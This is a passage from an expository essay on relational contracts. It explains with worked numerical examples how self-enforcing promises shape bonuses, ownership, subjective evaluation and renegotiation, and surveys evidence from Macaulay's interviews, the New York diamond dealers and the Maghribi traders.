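The option of trading on the spot market can make employment unsustainable even when employment would create more value. Suppose that a promised bonus of 40 creates 16 a period more than spot employment, that spot outsourcing creates 10 more than spot employment, and that the interest rate is 20 percent. If the parties could not return to the market, a breach would cost them 16/0.2 = 80, and the bonus would be credible. Because they can return, a breach costs them only 6/0.2 = 30, which is less than the bonus, so the promise is not credible. A smaller bonus doesn't help. With the effort costs that Baker and colleagues assume, a bonus of 20 would create 12 a period, only 2 more than the market. That difference is worth 10 today, which is again less than the bonus. The two may still be able to improve on the spot market as separate companies.

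The effect of P on outsourcing could also explain why companies buy their suppliers to secure their supplies. The economist Dennis Carlton called this a mystery, since a company can normally buy what it needs on the market at some price. In the ownership model, the supplier is tempted to break its promise when the price elsewhere is high, and the buyer is tempted when it is low. If prices swing widely enough, no promise between the two companies will hold, and the buyer does best to own the asset. This is true even if neither company dislikes risk.

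Baker and colleagues derive three other results:

- **Bonuses should be smaller inside firms.** A buyer who cheats a supplier still has to pay the haggled price, so it can credibly promise the supplier a larger bonus than it could promise an employee. Researchers could test this with payment records.
- **The best ownership can depend on the interest rate.** Suppose P is 55 or 5 and the future surplus is 4.2 a period. Either kind of ownership can sustain the bonus of 40 at interest rates up to 9.3 percent. Only employment can do so between 9.3 and 10.5 percent, and neither can above that.
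- **The size of the payoffs matters.** Suppose the range of P doubles but effort has only half as much effect on the chance of a high P. The supplier's incentives in the spot market stay the same, but the temptation to break a promise under outsourcing changes. In Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's well-known theory of ownership, which has no repeated dealings, only the effect of a little more effort matters.

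Baker and colleagues prove these results, and those on fallbacks and prices, for particular formulas for effort and output, and they call the results exploratory. The basic comparison of temptations does not depend on those formulas.

### Promises about decisions

The three economists later applied the same reasoning to promises about who makes decisions. Gibbons and colleagues describe their 1999 model of a parent company that promises to market what its research lab invents, including some products that would hurt the parent's existing sales. The lab works harder if it trusts the promise. But a boss can always take a decision back, so the economists call a subordinate's decision rights "loaned, not owned". If keeping the promise could cost the parent 6 and the future surplus is worth 5 today, the parent will break its word. It could instead make the lab a separate company with the right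 to market its own products. The lab would then have to promise to hold back the few products that would seriously harm the parent. If marketing one of these would earn the lab only 4, it will keep that promise.

They also interviewed people who negotiate alliances between companies. These negotiators rarely mentioned the investment problems that economists had written about and were more concerned with responding well to unforeseen events that no contract covered. Judy Lewent, then chief financial officer of the drug company Merck, told them that its best deals were those where "we put the contract in a drawer" and built a relationship on top. In the model that followed in 2011, a formal contract settles who makes each decision, and a relational contract guides how they make it.

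Suppose companies A and B must choose a launch date each period, and each gets nothing if the other's preferred date is chosen. In quiet periods, A's date is worth 3 to A and B's date is worth 5 to B. In busy periods, the figures are 12 and 8. The two kinds of period are equally likely. The companies do best if B gets its way in quiet periods and A in busy ones, which creates 8.5 per period on average. If A has the right to decide, it must give up 3 in quiet periods. If B has the right, it must give up 8 in busy periods. After a breach, they would do best to let A decide selfishly, which creates 7.5 on average. Cooperation therefore creates an extra 1 per period, and at an interest rate of 20 percent that future surplus is worth 5. A would give up 3 to keep it but B would not give up 8, so A should have the right to decide.

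Suppose the companies can also sign an enforceable contract about a single launch date at a cost of 1. After a breach, B would pay A to use B's date in quiet periods, and the average would be 8 instead of 7.5. The future surplus falls to 0.5 a period, worth 2.5, so A will no longer give way. Being able to write a cheap contract has reduced what the companies create from 8.5 to 8, much as a better measure did harm in the pay model.

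This may give companies a reason to merge. Williamson observed that courts usually refuse to hear disputes between divisions of the same firm. Gibbons and colleagues show that a merger can therefore help, because separate companies may keep paying for contracts where divisions would rely on promises. Barron, Gibbons and colleagues (2020) apply the idea of adaptation to the film business in *Relational Adaptation Under Reel Authority*. The exhibitor decides whether and when to show a film, and often renegotiates the formal revenue-sharing contract with the distributor afterwards. The distributor could use these renegotiations to reward helpful scheduling.

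### What happens after a breach

Baker and colleagues assume that after two parties fall out, one can sell the asset to the other at no cost. This is why the mediocre market did so much damage in the earlier example. A company that had cheated its employee could sell the machine to that employee and start haggling. If the sale cost the parties 10 in legal fees and delay, a breach would cost 40 instead of 30, which is just enough to make the bonus credible. Some cost to transferring assets therefore helps parties keep their promises.

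Halonen-Akatwijuka (2002), in *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership*, finds that the ownership arrangement that is worst for a single deal has an advantage in a lasting relationship, because it makes the punishment for a breach as severe as possible. But it also makes the gain from cheating as large as possible. Joint ownership is best when investment responds little to incentives. Letting the parties renegotiate ownership after a breach softens the punishment.

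Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, assume instead that partners separate after a breach. They also assume that neither partner can use a jointly owned asset without the other's consent, so the two must first haggle over who gets it. In their example, cooperation creates 17 a period. If the partners stayed together after a breach, they would create 14 under joint ownership and 11 if one of them owned the asset, so sole ownership would give them more to lose (6 a period instead of 3). If they separate, they create 9 a period either way, but haggling also leaves joint owners worse off, so joint ownership gives them more to lose. The best kind of ownership can therefore depend on whether partners separate after a breach.

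When Blonski and Herbold add joint ownership to the model of Baker and colleagues, it always beats employment. An employer can take the good and refuse to pay, but a joint owner cannot, and joint owners lose more from a break-up. A company in this model would choose either joint ownership or an outside supplier, and would never employ people. Employment is extremely common, so the model probably leaves out something important. One possible omission is that partners also separate for innocent reasons, and joint ownership increases their losses in those cases too.

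The ownership model also has only two parties, so it leaves out reputation with outsiders. If a breach would do enough damage to reputation under either kind of ownership, the choice between them no longer matters. The pay model can include outsiders more easily, because its employer could hire a new worker every period and rely on a reputation inside the firm, as in Bull's model.

The assumption that trust never returns is harder to defend. After a breach both parties would gain by starting again, and a promise that was credible at first would be credible again. But if they expect to make up, they lose much less by cheating. In the example where a breach costs 6 a period at an interest rate of 20 percent, the total loss is 12.6 if the quarrel lasts three periods and 30 if it never ends. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their paper on pay but set it aside, because game theorists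 had not agreed on how to treat renegotiation and labour market institutions would affect it. They also do not look for the harshest punishment the parties could credibly threaten. They still expect their main results to hold, because these rest on the idea that people can cooperate more when their relationship is worth more.

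## Levin on the best agreement that can enforce itself

Baker and colleagues compared particular ways of organising a deal, and assumed that a breach ends trust for good. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, looked for the most valuable agreement that two parties could keep without a court. Many agreements are possible, because this month's pay could depend on everything that has happened since the parties met. Levin showed that they can usually ignore most of this history, because the best agreement repeats one pay scheme every period. A single inequality determines which schemes the parties can keep. Work is harder to reward when only the principal can judge it, and the best agreement of the kind Levin studied then sometimes ends a relationship in which nobody has done anything wrong.

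### The model

Each period has five steps:

1. The principal offers a fixed payment, which a court will enforce, and promises a further payment that depends on performance.
2. The agent accepts or refuses. If the agent refuses, both take their outside options for that period.
3. The agent learns how costly effort will be this period and decides how much to make. The cost is a fresh draw each time, so a bad month says nothing about the next one.
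4. Effort and luck together determine the output, which goes to the principal.
5. The parties decide whether to make the promised payment. If it is positive, the principal owes a bonus. If it is negative, the agent owes a penalty.

Both parties are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about average amounts. Levin studies three gaps in what they know.

| Case | What the principal sees | What the agent sees |
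|---|---|---|
| Hidden effort | Output, but not effort | Both |
| Hidden costs | Effort, but not what it cost the agent | Both |
| Subjective evaluation | Output, but not effort | Effort, but not output |

The parties can divide the surplus however they like, as long as each gets at least its outside option. Raising the first fixed payment by 5 moves 5 from the principal to the agent without changing any later decision, because the agent gets it regardless of performance. The parties can therefore look for the agreement with the largest surplus first, then decide how to split it.

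A similar argument shows why the parties can use the same scheme in every period. Suppose an agreement rewards good work partly with better terms next year, which are worth 6 to the agent today. The principal could instead add 6 to this year's bonus and leave next year's terms alone, and the agent's total reward would be the same. The principal pays 6 more now but expects 6 more later, so it is no more tempted to renege. If the parties make this swap after every possible result, each period starts on the same terms.

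The principal and agent also never need to waste surplus after a poor result, as long as both can see the result and whether the principal has paid what it promised. They can punish the agent by moving money to the principal, who has done nothing to deserve punishment. Two partners who cannot see each other's effort cannot do this so easily, because taking money from one might reward the other for shirking.

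The swap would no longer be harmless if the agent disliked risk, because the agent would rather have the reward for a good year spread over several years. Watson's (2021) survey of these models, *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, also lists work in which the best terms change over time because there are limits on what the parties can pay each other.

### How far pay can vary

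Levin's dynamic enforcement constraint is the condition that Baker and colleagues found for employment, written with δ instead of r. It again comes from adding up the most that each party would pay to keep its share of the future surplus. If S is the surplus per period above the outside options, then

highest pay − lowest pay ≤ δS/(1 − δ).

With a surplus of 5 and δ = 0.9, the largest gap is 45. If the principal gets 2 of the 5, it can credibly promise a bonus of up to 18, and the agent will pay a penalty of up to 27. If the principal gets all 5, it can credibly promise a bonus of up to 45, but the agent will pay no penalty. At δ = 0.5, the largest gap is only 5.

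Levin shows that no cleverer agreement can get round this limit in the cases of hidden effort and hidden costs.

### Hidden effort and two levels of pay

When the principal cannot see effort, pay has to depend on results. If courts enforced the whole contract, a risk-neutral agent could pay the principal a fixed fee and keep everything the work produced. A self-enforcing agreement may not be able to make pay vary that much, so the parties have to get the strongest incentive they can from a limited difference between the highest and lowest pay.

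Suppose the largest credible gap is 45 and there are four possible results.

| Result | Chance if the agent works | Chance if the agent shirks | Graded pay | Two-level pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 20% | 30% | 15 | 0 |
| Good | 30% | 20% | 30 | 45 |
| Excellent | 40% | 10% | 45 | 45 |

Working raises the agent's average pay from 15 to 30 under graded pay, a gain of 15, and from 13.5 to 31.5 under two-level pay, a gain of 18. If the work costs the agent 17, the agent will do it only under two-level pay.

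The best scheme gives the highest possible pay for every result that is more likely when the agent works, and the lowest for every other result. Pay in between would leave part of the gap between the two unused. Levin proves this for effort that can vary continuously, comparing how likely each result is with how likely it would be if the agent worked slightly less hard. The proof relies on standard assumptions about how effort affects results, and under them a single threshold separates the results that earn high pay from those that earn low pay. In the model, the agent chooses effort only once a period. A salesman who could follow his own figures might ease off once he had passed the threshold, which may be one reason many real bonus schemes are graded.

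### Hidden costs and equal effort

Now suppose the employer can see how much the worker does but not how hard it was. The worker has easy days and hard days, equally often. Each unit of work costs the worker 10 on an easy day and 12 on a hard day. The first four units in a day are worth 15 each to the employer, the fifth is worth 14, the sixth 11 and the seventh 9. The efficient amounts are therefore six units on an easy day and five on a hard one.

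To get five units on a hard day, the employer must pay 60 more than it pays for no work. On an easy day, the worker could do five units at a cost of 50 and keep 10. Six units cost the worker 60 on an easy day, so to get them the employer must pay 70 more than it pays for no work. With outside options of zero and δ = 0.75, the largest credible gap in pay is three times the average surplus.

| Units on an easy day | Units on a hard day | Average surplus | Pay gap needed | Largest credible gap |
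|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 19.5 | 70 | 58.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 60 | 57 |
| 5 | 4 | 18 | 58 | 54 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 48 | 48 |

Only the last of these is credible, and no other combination does better. The worker does four units every day, which is too little on both kinds of day. If the employer could see which kind of day it was, it could pay exactly the cost of the work each time. Five units on easy days and four on hard ones would then need a gap of only 50, and the surplus would be 18.

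Levin finds the same pattern with a continuous range of costs. Requiring more effort at any cost level raises the pay that every lower-cost type must get, since each could pretend that its costs were higher. Extra effort from any type therefore uses up some of the gap, and when the constraint binds, every type works less than the efficient amount under the best agreement. In standard contract theory, where courts enforce the deal, the lowest-cost type works the efficient amount. Under Levin's best agreement, the lower-cost types all exert the same effort, and sometimes every type does.

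The example also shows how suddenly cooperation can fail. If δ drops slightly below 0.75, an agreement for four units a day is no longer credible, and the worker does nothing. Asking for three units instead doesn't help, because it reduces the surplus in the same proportion as the gap that the work requires.

### When only the principal can judge the work

Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, explains subjective evaluation with the example of an analyst who writes a report for a boss. Both can see how long the report is, but only the boss knows how useful it was. This is a harder problem than hidden effort, because the analyst cannot tell whether a boss who withholds a bonus is being honest about the report's usefulness.

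Suppose a useful report is worth 80, and half the analyst's reports are useful if he works but none are if he shirks. Working costs him 10, so the surplus from working is 40 − 10 = 30 a period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a relationship in which he always works is worth 300. Because working gives him only a one-in-two chance of a good evaluation, he will bear the cost of 10 only if a good evaluation leaves him at least 20 better off than a bad one.

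The boss will always give whichever evaluation costs less, so the boss has a reason to be honest only if good and bad evaluations leave the boss equally well off. This means that when a bad evaluation leaves the analyst 20 worse off, the boss gains nothing and the two together lose 20. Half of an honest worker's evaluations are bad, so the average loss is 10 a period out of the 30.

MacLeod's *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (2003) studied this problem in a one-off deal. Lang (2023) quotes his conclusion that it is "impossible to elicit subjective information" if whatever one party pays, the other receives. In MacLeod's solution, the principal pays the same amount after every evaluation, but after a bad one some of the money is wasted instead of going to the agent. He meant this "money burning" mainly as shorthand for the costs of conflict at work. It occasionally happens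 literally, as when some baseball teams fine players and give the money to charity.

In a lasting relationship, the parties can destroy surplus by separating. Levin considers agreements with full review, in which the principal reveals its evaluation after every period. The best of these again uses only two grades, and a poor grade leads to termination, either for certain or with some probability. In the example, a one-in-nine chance of termination after each poor grade is enough. The relationship is then worth 200, so a one-in-nine chance of losing it next period is an expected loss of 0.9 × 200/9 = 20 in present value.

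How the 200 is split determines whether there is also a bonus. If 90 of it belongs to the boss, the risk of termination after a bad report costs the boss 9. If the boss also pays a bonus of 9 for a good report, it loses 9 either way and gains nothing by lying. After a bad report, the analyst loses the bonus of 9 and 11 in future gains, which add up to the 20. If the boss instead pays a fixed wage of 40, it breaks even on average and doesn't care whether the analyst stays, so no bonus is needed.

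In this example, an analyst who works hard every period will lose his job after 18 periods on average, even though neither side has cheated. Both know this because the agreement gives him every reason to work. If effort were hidden but both could see output, the principal could have withheld the bonus after a poor result and continued the relationship. Fuchs shows that Shapiro and Stiglitz's contract is the best one in their special case, where employers never dismiss an honest worker by mistake, so the threat of dismissal causes no loss.

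### Reviewing less often

Fuchs found that full review is generally wasteful. Suppose the boss evaluates the analyst only every few periods and may dismiss him only if every report since the last review was bad.

| Periods between reviews | Value of the relationship | Chance of dismissal if every report was bad | Average periods before an honest analyst is dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 11% | 18 |
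| 2 | 247 | 20% | 40 |
| 3 | 263 | 42% | 58 |
| 4 | 271 | 90% | 71 |

According to Fuchs, longer reviews work better because the same threat deters shirking in every period at once, not because four bad reports are stronger evidence of shirking than one. Without discounting, a review of one report requires a threatened loss of 20, which occurs half the time. With two reports, the analyst's effort on the first matters only if the second is bad, so the threatened loss must double to 40, but it occurs only a quarter of the time. With three, it is 80 and occurs an eighth of the time. The expected loss is 10 per review whatever the review's length, so longer reviews lower the expected loss per period.

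The threat cannot exceed the value of the relationship, so a review can last only so long. In the example, a five-period review would need a dismissal probability of 197 percent. More patient parties can use longer reviews, and they lose almost nothing as δ approaches 1.

These reviews only work if the analyst doesn't know how he is doing. If he learned that his first report was good, he would know his job was safe until the next review and could stop working. Fuchs shows that a contract with a constant wage, no bonuses and no feedback before dismissal can do as well as any other. In the best contracts of this kind, past results permanently affect the risk of dismissal, instead of being discarded at each review. He cites evidence that only a quarter of workers report bonuses based on subjective evaluation, but this is weak support because employers might also pay flat wages to protect workers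 from risk.

Real workers usually have some idea of how good their work was. Chan and Zheng (2009) find that the parties lose more surplus when the worker's and employer's impressions of the work are more closely correlated. They conclude that the employer should punish poor later work even after a good start, and let good later work make up for a bad start. *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018) gets a simpler scheme by restricting the equilibria it considers. The employer in its model gives pass-or-fail reports, each based only on work since the last report, and relies entirely on the threat of dismissal.

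Involving other people can make it unnecessary to destroy surplus. If the boss employs two analysts and must give a prize to the better one, the prize costs the same whoever wins, so the boss has no reason to lie. In the example, a prize of 40 is enough to make both work. Alternatively, a supervisor on a fixed wage could evaluate the work. Fuchs acknowledges that the analysts could agree to slack off or could undermine each other, and that someone could bribe the supervisor.

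Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2022), in *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation*, raise a more basic objection. All the two-party agreements above require the principal to be exactly indifferent between giving a good and a bad evaluation. If an unrelated shock makes the relationship slightly more or less valuable to the principal, it will base its evaluation on the shock instead of on the work, so the agent has no reason to make an effort. However small these shocks are, there is no equilibrium in which the agent works every period.

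Their remedy uses self-evaluation. The agent occasionally shirks, at random, and both parties report simultaneously at the end of each period. The principal says whether the output was good, and the agent says whether he worked. If the reports don't match, the relationship is more likely to end. A principal that saw good output expects the agent to say he worked, so it has a definite reason to tell the truth. The occasional shirking is necessary because a principal that knew the agent always worked would always report good output, whatever it saw. If both parties are patient enough, the loss can be close to zero. Many firms ask employees to evaluate themselves, but probably few plan for shirking.

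### Would the parties carry out the punishment?

Baker and colleagues had set aside the problem that parties who expect to make up after a breach have little to lose by cheating.

Levin shows that when both parties can see a breach, they can punish it by changing how they split the surplus and keep cooperating. The job from the start of this account costs the agent 30 and is worth 40 to the principal. If the principal withholds the promised bonus, the two carry on with the same job, but the principal must now pay a fixed salary of 40. It loses the same 10 a period as it would if the relationship had ended. If the agent shirks, the terms shift in the principal's favor. The surplus is the same after every breach, so they can't both gain by renegotiating. Levin calls such an agreement strongly optimal, and shows that whenever a best agreement exists, a strongly optimal one exists too.

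Changing the split does not work for subjective evaluation, because a bad evaluation has to leave the two parties worse off in total. When the analyst is due to be dismissed, both could gain by discarding the evaluation and starting again, and if they expect to do so, he has no reason to work.

The threat of dismissal is more believable if the boss can immediately replace the analyst with someone just as good. The boss then loses nothing by dismissing him, while the analyst has to look for another job. The analyst might offer to come back for less, but at lower pay he would have less to lose and might shirk. The boss would be more tempted if the analyst offered a one-off payment to be taken back, but the prospect of such a payment would also give the boss a reason to write false bad evaluations.

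Levin's answer for visible breaches also leaves out bargaining. It assumes that a principal that has broken its word will accept terms that give it nothing, however much bargaining power it has. Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020) model the bargaining in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*. In their model, the parties can renegotiate everything at the start of every period, including the written contract and their informal understandings. They always reach an efficient deal and divide the gain from agreeing in proportion to their bargaining power. Past conduct matters because it affects what they would do that period if the talks failed.

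Watson's survey illustrates this with a worker who can choose one of three projects or do nothing. The labels here are added for clarity.

| Choice | Cost to the worker | Revenue to the manager | Joint gain | Chance of a good signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best project | 11 | 19 | 8 | 1/2 |
| Cheap project | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1/4 |
| Costly project | 22 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The manager can see which project the worker chose, but a court can verify only the signal. No court-enforced bonus gets the worker to choose the best project. With a bonus of 4 for a good signal, the worker loses 9 on the best project and breaks even on the cheap one. The manager must therefore make up at least 9 by treating the worker better later.

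If the parties could choose any split without bargaining, as in Levin's answer, they could reward the worker with up to 8 a period. That is enough to sustain the best project if 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9, or δ ≥ 0.53. But a manager who owes a reward can try to bargain it down. Suppose that if the talks fail, a worker who chose the best project last time will do nothing this period. Agreeing avoids that loss of 8, so a worker with half the bargaining power gets 4. A worker who chose badly last time would get nothing. The reward for choosing well is therefore only 4 a period, and δ must be at least 0.69. A worker with no bargaining power gets no reward, so the parties cannot sustain the best project however patient they are.

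With a written bonus of 28, the worker gives up only 3 by choosing the best project, instead of 9. But the bonus also guarantees the worker 6 a period from the other two projects, which leaves little room to reward or punish. Watson and colleagues find that the best contract sets the bonus at 28 for the current period and 4 for all later ones. Each period the parties renegotiate and raise the current bonus back to 28, so the lower bonus never takes effect. But because of it, they would lose more by failing to agree, which gives the worker more to bargain over. With equal bargaining power, cooperation then requires a δ of only 0.5.

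In another example from Watson and colleagues, the contract sets mild monitoring for now and strict monitoring for the future, but each period the parties relax the strict rules before they take effect. They point out that many organisations have strict formal rules that managers routinely let employees bend. United's pilots similarly waived contract rules while relations were good.

In Watson and colleagues' model, better courts never make informal cooperation harder. Baker and colleagues found instead that a good enough formal measure can make it impossible for any informal promise to hold. The results differ because Baker and colleagues assume that after a breach the parties can write a new formal contract but never trust each other again, while Watson and colleagues let them renegotiate both the formal contract and the informal agreement. Watson and colleagues' assumption seems closer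 to how United and its pilots behaved, though a customer cheated by one of many similar suppliers may leave rather than renegotiate.

Free renegotiation makes subjective evaluation even harder. If the parties always return to an efficient deal, their joint gain is the same after every evaluation. So if the boss is indifferent between giving a good and a bad evaluation, the analyst is indifferent too, at least when only the boss reports. The arrangement would need a third party, such as a replacement worker, a rival for the prize or a charity that receives the fine.

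### Not knowing what the relationship is worth

Everything so far assumes that each side knows how much the other stands to lose. But workers often can't tell whether their employer is planning to close the factory and move. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studies a principal who alone knows whether its outside option is poor or good.

In a simplified version, a committed employer gains 10 a period from the relationship and an uncommitted one gains 4. At an interest rate of 20 percent, these future gains are worth 50 and 20 today, so the committed employer can be trusted to pay a bonus of up to 50 and the uncommitted one only up to 20. If the employer makes the offers, promising 50 doesn't show which type it is. The committed type would like to prove itself this way, but the uncommitted type would be even more eager to make the same promise, because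 it could get the extra effort and then not pay the bonus.

Halac finds two possible outcomes. Both types of employer may promise the small bonus, so the committed employer gets less effort than it could have paid for. Or both may promise a large one, and the uncommitted employer eventually reneges. The second outcome is better only if the employer is likely enough to be committed. In the simplified version, workers who think the chance is 80 percent expect a promised 50 to bring them 40 on average, which is a stronger incentive than a safe 20. If they think the chance is 30 percent, they expect only 15, less than the safe 20. Each time the employer pays, the workers become more confident, so effort may grow over the years in relationships that survive.

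If the workers make the offers, a committed employer instead wants to "play hard to get" and pretend that it could easily leave, so that the workers ask for less. The workers can find out the truth only if the parties discount the future heavily, in which case an uncommitted employer reveals itself by rejecting the first offer. In Levin's model, bargaining power affects only how the parties share the surplus, but here it also affects how much surplus they create and whether the relationship is likely to end in a default or a strike.

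Halac mentions the investment banks First Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut discretionary bonuses, and Eastman Kodak, which introduced guaranteed severance pay because uncertainty about a takeover was demoralising its staff. She also cites studies which found that firms that have made many informal promises to workers tend to choose accounting methods that raise reported profits, while firms that face strong unions try to make profits look smaller. Both patterns fit the model, although firms might also want to report high profits to please shareholders.

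The agent's private information can also be lasting. In Levin's model, the agent draws a new cost every period, so revealing a low cost in one period does no harm later. If some agents always have lower costs than others, an agent who reveals this risks facing higher demands from then on. In later work, Malcomson shows that when the parties cannot commit to behaving inefficiently in the future, a relational contract cannot fully separate such agents. It can at most sort them into a few broad groups, each with its own terms and the same members over time. He gives employment and Toyota's suppliers as examples.

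## Interviews, case studies and historical records

In the models, people keep promises that no court will enforce when they have enough future trade to lose. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms to learn how firms dealt with each other in practice. Most of the companies were manufacturers, and all but two had plants in Wisconsin.

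Buyers and sellers usually agreed on the goods and the price, but often on little else. A buyer would send an order form with terms on the back, the seller would reply with a form whose terms contradicted them, and both would file the papers without reading the fine print. A packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that 60 to 75 percent of them lacked either agreed terms or a binding contract. The manufacturer was taking a risk, because it printed each customer's design on the packaging and could not sell that packaging to anyone else.

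Seven people told Macaulay that their firms regularly agreed to supply whatever quantity a customer turned out to need. Wisconsin courts probably would not have enforced these deals. Three of the seven were company lawyers who knew this, and none of the seven thought it mattered. But two makers of special industrial machines negotiated every contract in full, because a single machine tied up so much of their capital.

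| What people said | Number |
|---|---|
| Purchasing agents whose forms often conflicted with their suppliers' forms | 10 of 12 |
| Purchasing agents who expected to be able to cancel orders freely | 10 of 10 |
| Salespeople who often had to accept cancellations | 17 of 17 |
| Purchasing agents who had ever had a contract dispute with lawyers on both sides | 5 of 12 |
| Sales managers who had ever had one | 2 of 10 |
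| Purchasing agents and sales managers who had ever taken a case through trial | 0 of 22 |

The most obvious reason to perform well was the hope of further orders. Some buyers sent each supplier's top managers a report card, and too many Ds and Fs could get a salesman or production supervisor into trouble. Salesmen hated facing angry customers and pressed the production staff, who could lose their jobs if they let customers down too often. Many salesmen and purchasing agents had known each other for years and did each other favours. Buyers also needed their suppliers' goodwill in case goods became scarce. Firms that behaved badly became a subject of gossip at trade association meetings and country clubs.

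Companies were more willing to sue after a relationship had ended. Macaulay thought the most common business contract case in the appeal courts was a dealer suing a manufacturer for cancelling its franchise. The dealer has no future trade with the manufacturer to protect and may still be paying for a showroom lease.

Interviews like these can show which sanctions people use and how they work, but not how often they fail. Firms that cheat and get away with it have little reason to tell an interviewer, and firms ruined by someone else's cheating may no longer exist to be interviewed. Macaulay warned that his choice of companies might have biased the results. In a comment printed with the paper, the sociologist William Evan asked how common such informal dealings were. Court records don't settle this either. Only 2,779 of the 58,293 civil cases filed in federal district courts in the 1961 fiscal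 year concerned private contracts, but some victims may not have sued because it would have cost more than they could win.

### How a group can punish a cheat

Two people who rarely meet have little to lose by cheating each other. A group can increase that loss if its other members also refuse to deal with anyone who cheats.

Suppose a principal hires a different agent each year and returns to the same one every 12 years. The job costs the agent 30 and is worth 40 to the principal, the promised bonus is 30, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. If the principal withholds the bonus and only the cheated agent refuses to work for it again, the principal loses 10 every 12 years. That loss is worth about 4.7 today, less than the 30 it keeps. If all 12 agents refuse, it loses 10 every year, which is worth 100 today, so the promise is credible. The promise would still be credible if only three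 in ten of the agents heard about the withheld bonus and refused to work for the principal.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori studied how little people need to know about each other to keep cooperating. In the most extreme case, they meet at random and know only what has happened to them. Anyone who meets a cheat then starts cheating everyone else, and the cheating spreads until nobody cooperates. If people are patient enough, the fear of setting this off keeps them honest. But a single mistake can destroy trade for the whole group, and in a larger group the breakdown takes longer to reach the person who caused it. Kandori's other solution is to give each person a label that shows whether they have recently broken the rules. Partners can then punish the guilty for a fixed time and keep trading with everyone else.

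Somebody has to keep track of the labels. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) modelled private judges of the kind that served medieval trade fairs. Their system works as follows:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has failed to pay damages in the past.
2. If both have clean records, they trade.
3. A trader whose partner cheats can complain to the judge, but only if he paid for the check first.
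4. The judge awards damages. He cannot force the cheat to pay, but he records a refusal, and nobody will trade honestly with the cheat until he pays.

Suppose cheating brings in 30, the damages are 35, and honest trade is worth 10 a year. A cheat will pay the 35 to protect future trade worth 100, so cheating leaves him 5 worse off. The third step gives traders a reason to pay for the check, because a trader who skipped it could not complain, so his partner would cheat him. The International Center for Law & Economics explains in an account of the model that reputation can then support honest trade even between merchants who never meet again.

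### Diamond dealers

The New York Diamond Dealers Club runs a modern system of this kind. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) described how its 2,000 members made binding deals with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche", meaning luck and blessing. Sellers often let buyers take the stones and pay 30 or 60 days later.

Members had to bring their disputes to the club's own arbitrators. They filed about 150 complaints a year, of which 30 to 40 went to judgment. If the loser paid within ten working days, the club officially kept the case secret. Otherwise it posted the loser's picture in the clubroom and informed the other diamond exchanges in a world federation of 20. The arbitrators could also impose fines. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then found that he had mislaid it. The arbitrators ordered him to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

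Dealers had good reasons to avoid ordinary courts. Many had little spare cash, so one unpaid bill could stop them from buying stones or paying their own debts. A New York lawsuit could take three years, and courts were reluctant to compensate dealers for deals they missed in the meantime. A lawsuit would also have made the trade's secrets public.

The courts still gave the system some help by upholding the members' agreement to arbitrate, and they could enforce an award if a dealer refused to pay. Bernstein nevertheless concluded that dealers kept their word mainly out of fear for their reputations. Non-members had no right to the club's arbitration, yet rarely sued each other, and members insisted that they offered non-members the same terms. The club kept no price records that could confirm this. It also kept no record of the volume of trade, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from the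 150 complaints a year. Those complaints also exclude losses that dealers quietly accepted.

Several of the trade's customs limited the temptation to cheat or preserved what a cheat had to lose:

- **Auctions.** Dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auction, where a breach was less likely.
- **Suspension.** The arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them, because an expelled dealer had nothing more to lose and might sue the club.
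- **Slow entry.** A newcomer needed two years in the trade to apply, and then spent two years on probation. It took a long time to build a good name, so a dealer could not abandon a bad one as easily as people can discard an online identity.

Some trades punish a breach less heavily. In the American cotton industry, some merchants and mills refuse to deal for a while or gossip a little, then start cooperating again.

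A group can also use its power against someone who has cheated nobody. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was that he published a list of diamond prices, which threatened dealers' profits. Rapaport challenged the expulsion in court, and the club readmitted him in a settlement. Other dealers found the list useful, and he later became one of the club's arbitrators. The club could ruin a dealer who didn't pay his debts because other dealers had their own reasons to avoid him, but few had such a reason to avoid Rapaport.

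This kind of cooperation can also break down. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman 2017) reports that diamond merchants have come to trust each other less and have lost confidence in the trade's arbitration. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes how low-wage workers in India displaced better-paid Western merchants and how the mining company De Beers began selling directly to consumers. If these changes reduced what dealers expected to earn from future trade, the models would predict more cheating.

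### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders are the best-known and most disputed historical example of group reputation. They were Jewish merchants from North Africa who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could steal them or lie about the price he got. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the merchants formed a "coalition" based on reputation, in which an agent who cheated one of them could expect to lose the business of the rest.

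Merchants whom an agent had never cheated also needed a reason not to hire him. In Greif's model, the reason is that a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose an agent could steal 30 today, and the merchant offers him a yearly premium above his outside option, starting next year. The interest rate is 10 percent, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that the job ends for innocent reasons before the next payment. An agent with a clean record would immediately find another post, so he can count on the premium for life, and 3 a year is enough to keep him honest (3/0.1 = 30). A known cheat expects nobody else to hire him once this job ends. Because his premium may soon stop, it must be 11.25 a year to be worth 30 today. The merchant therefore saves money by hiring an agent with a clean record, even if he thinks the cheat is by nature no worse than other agents.

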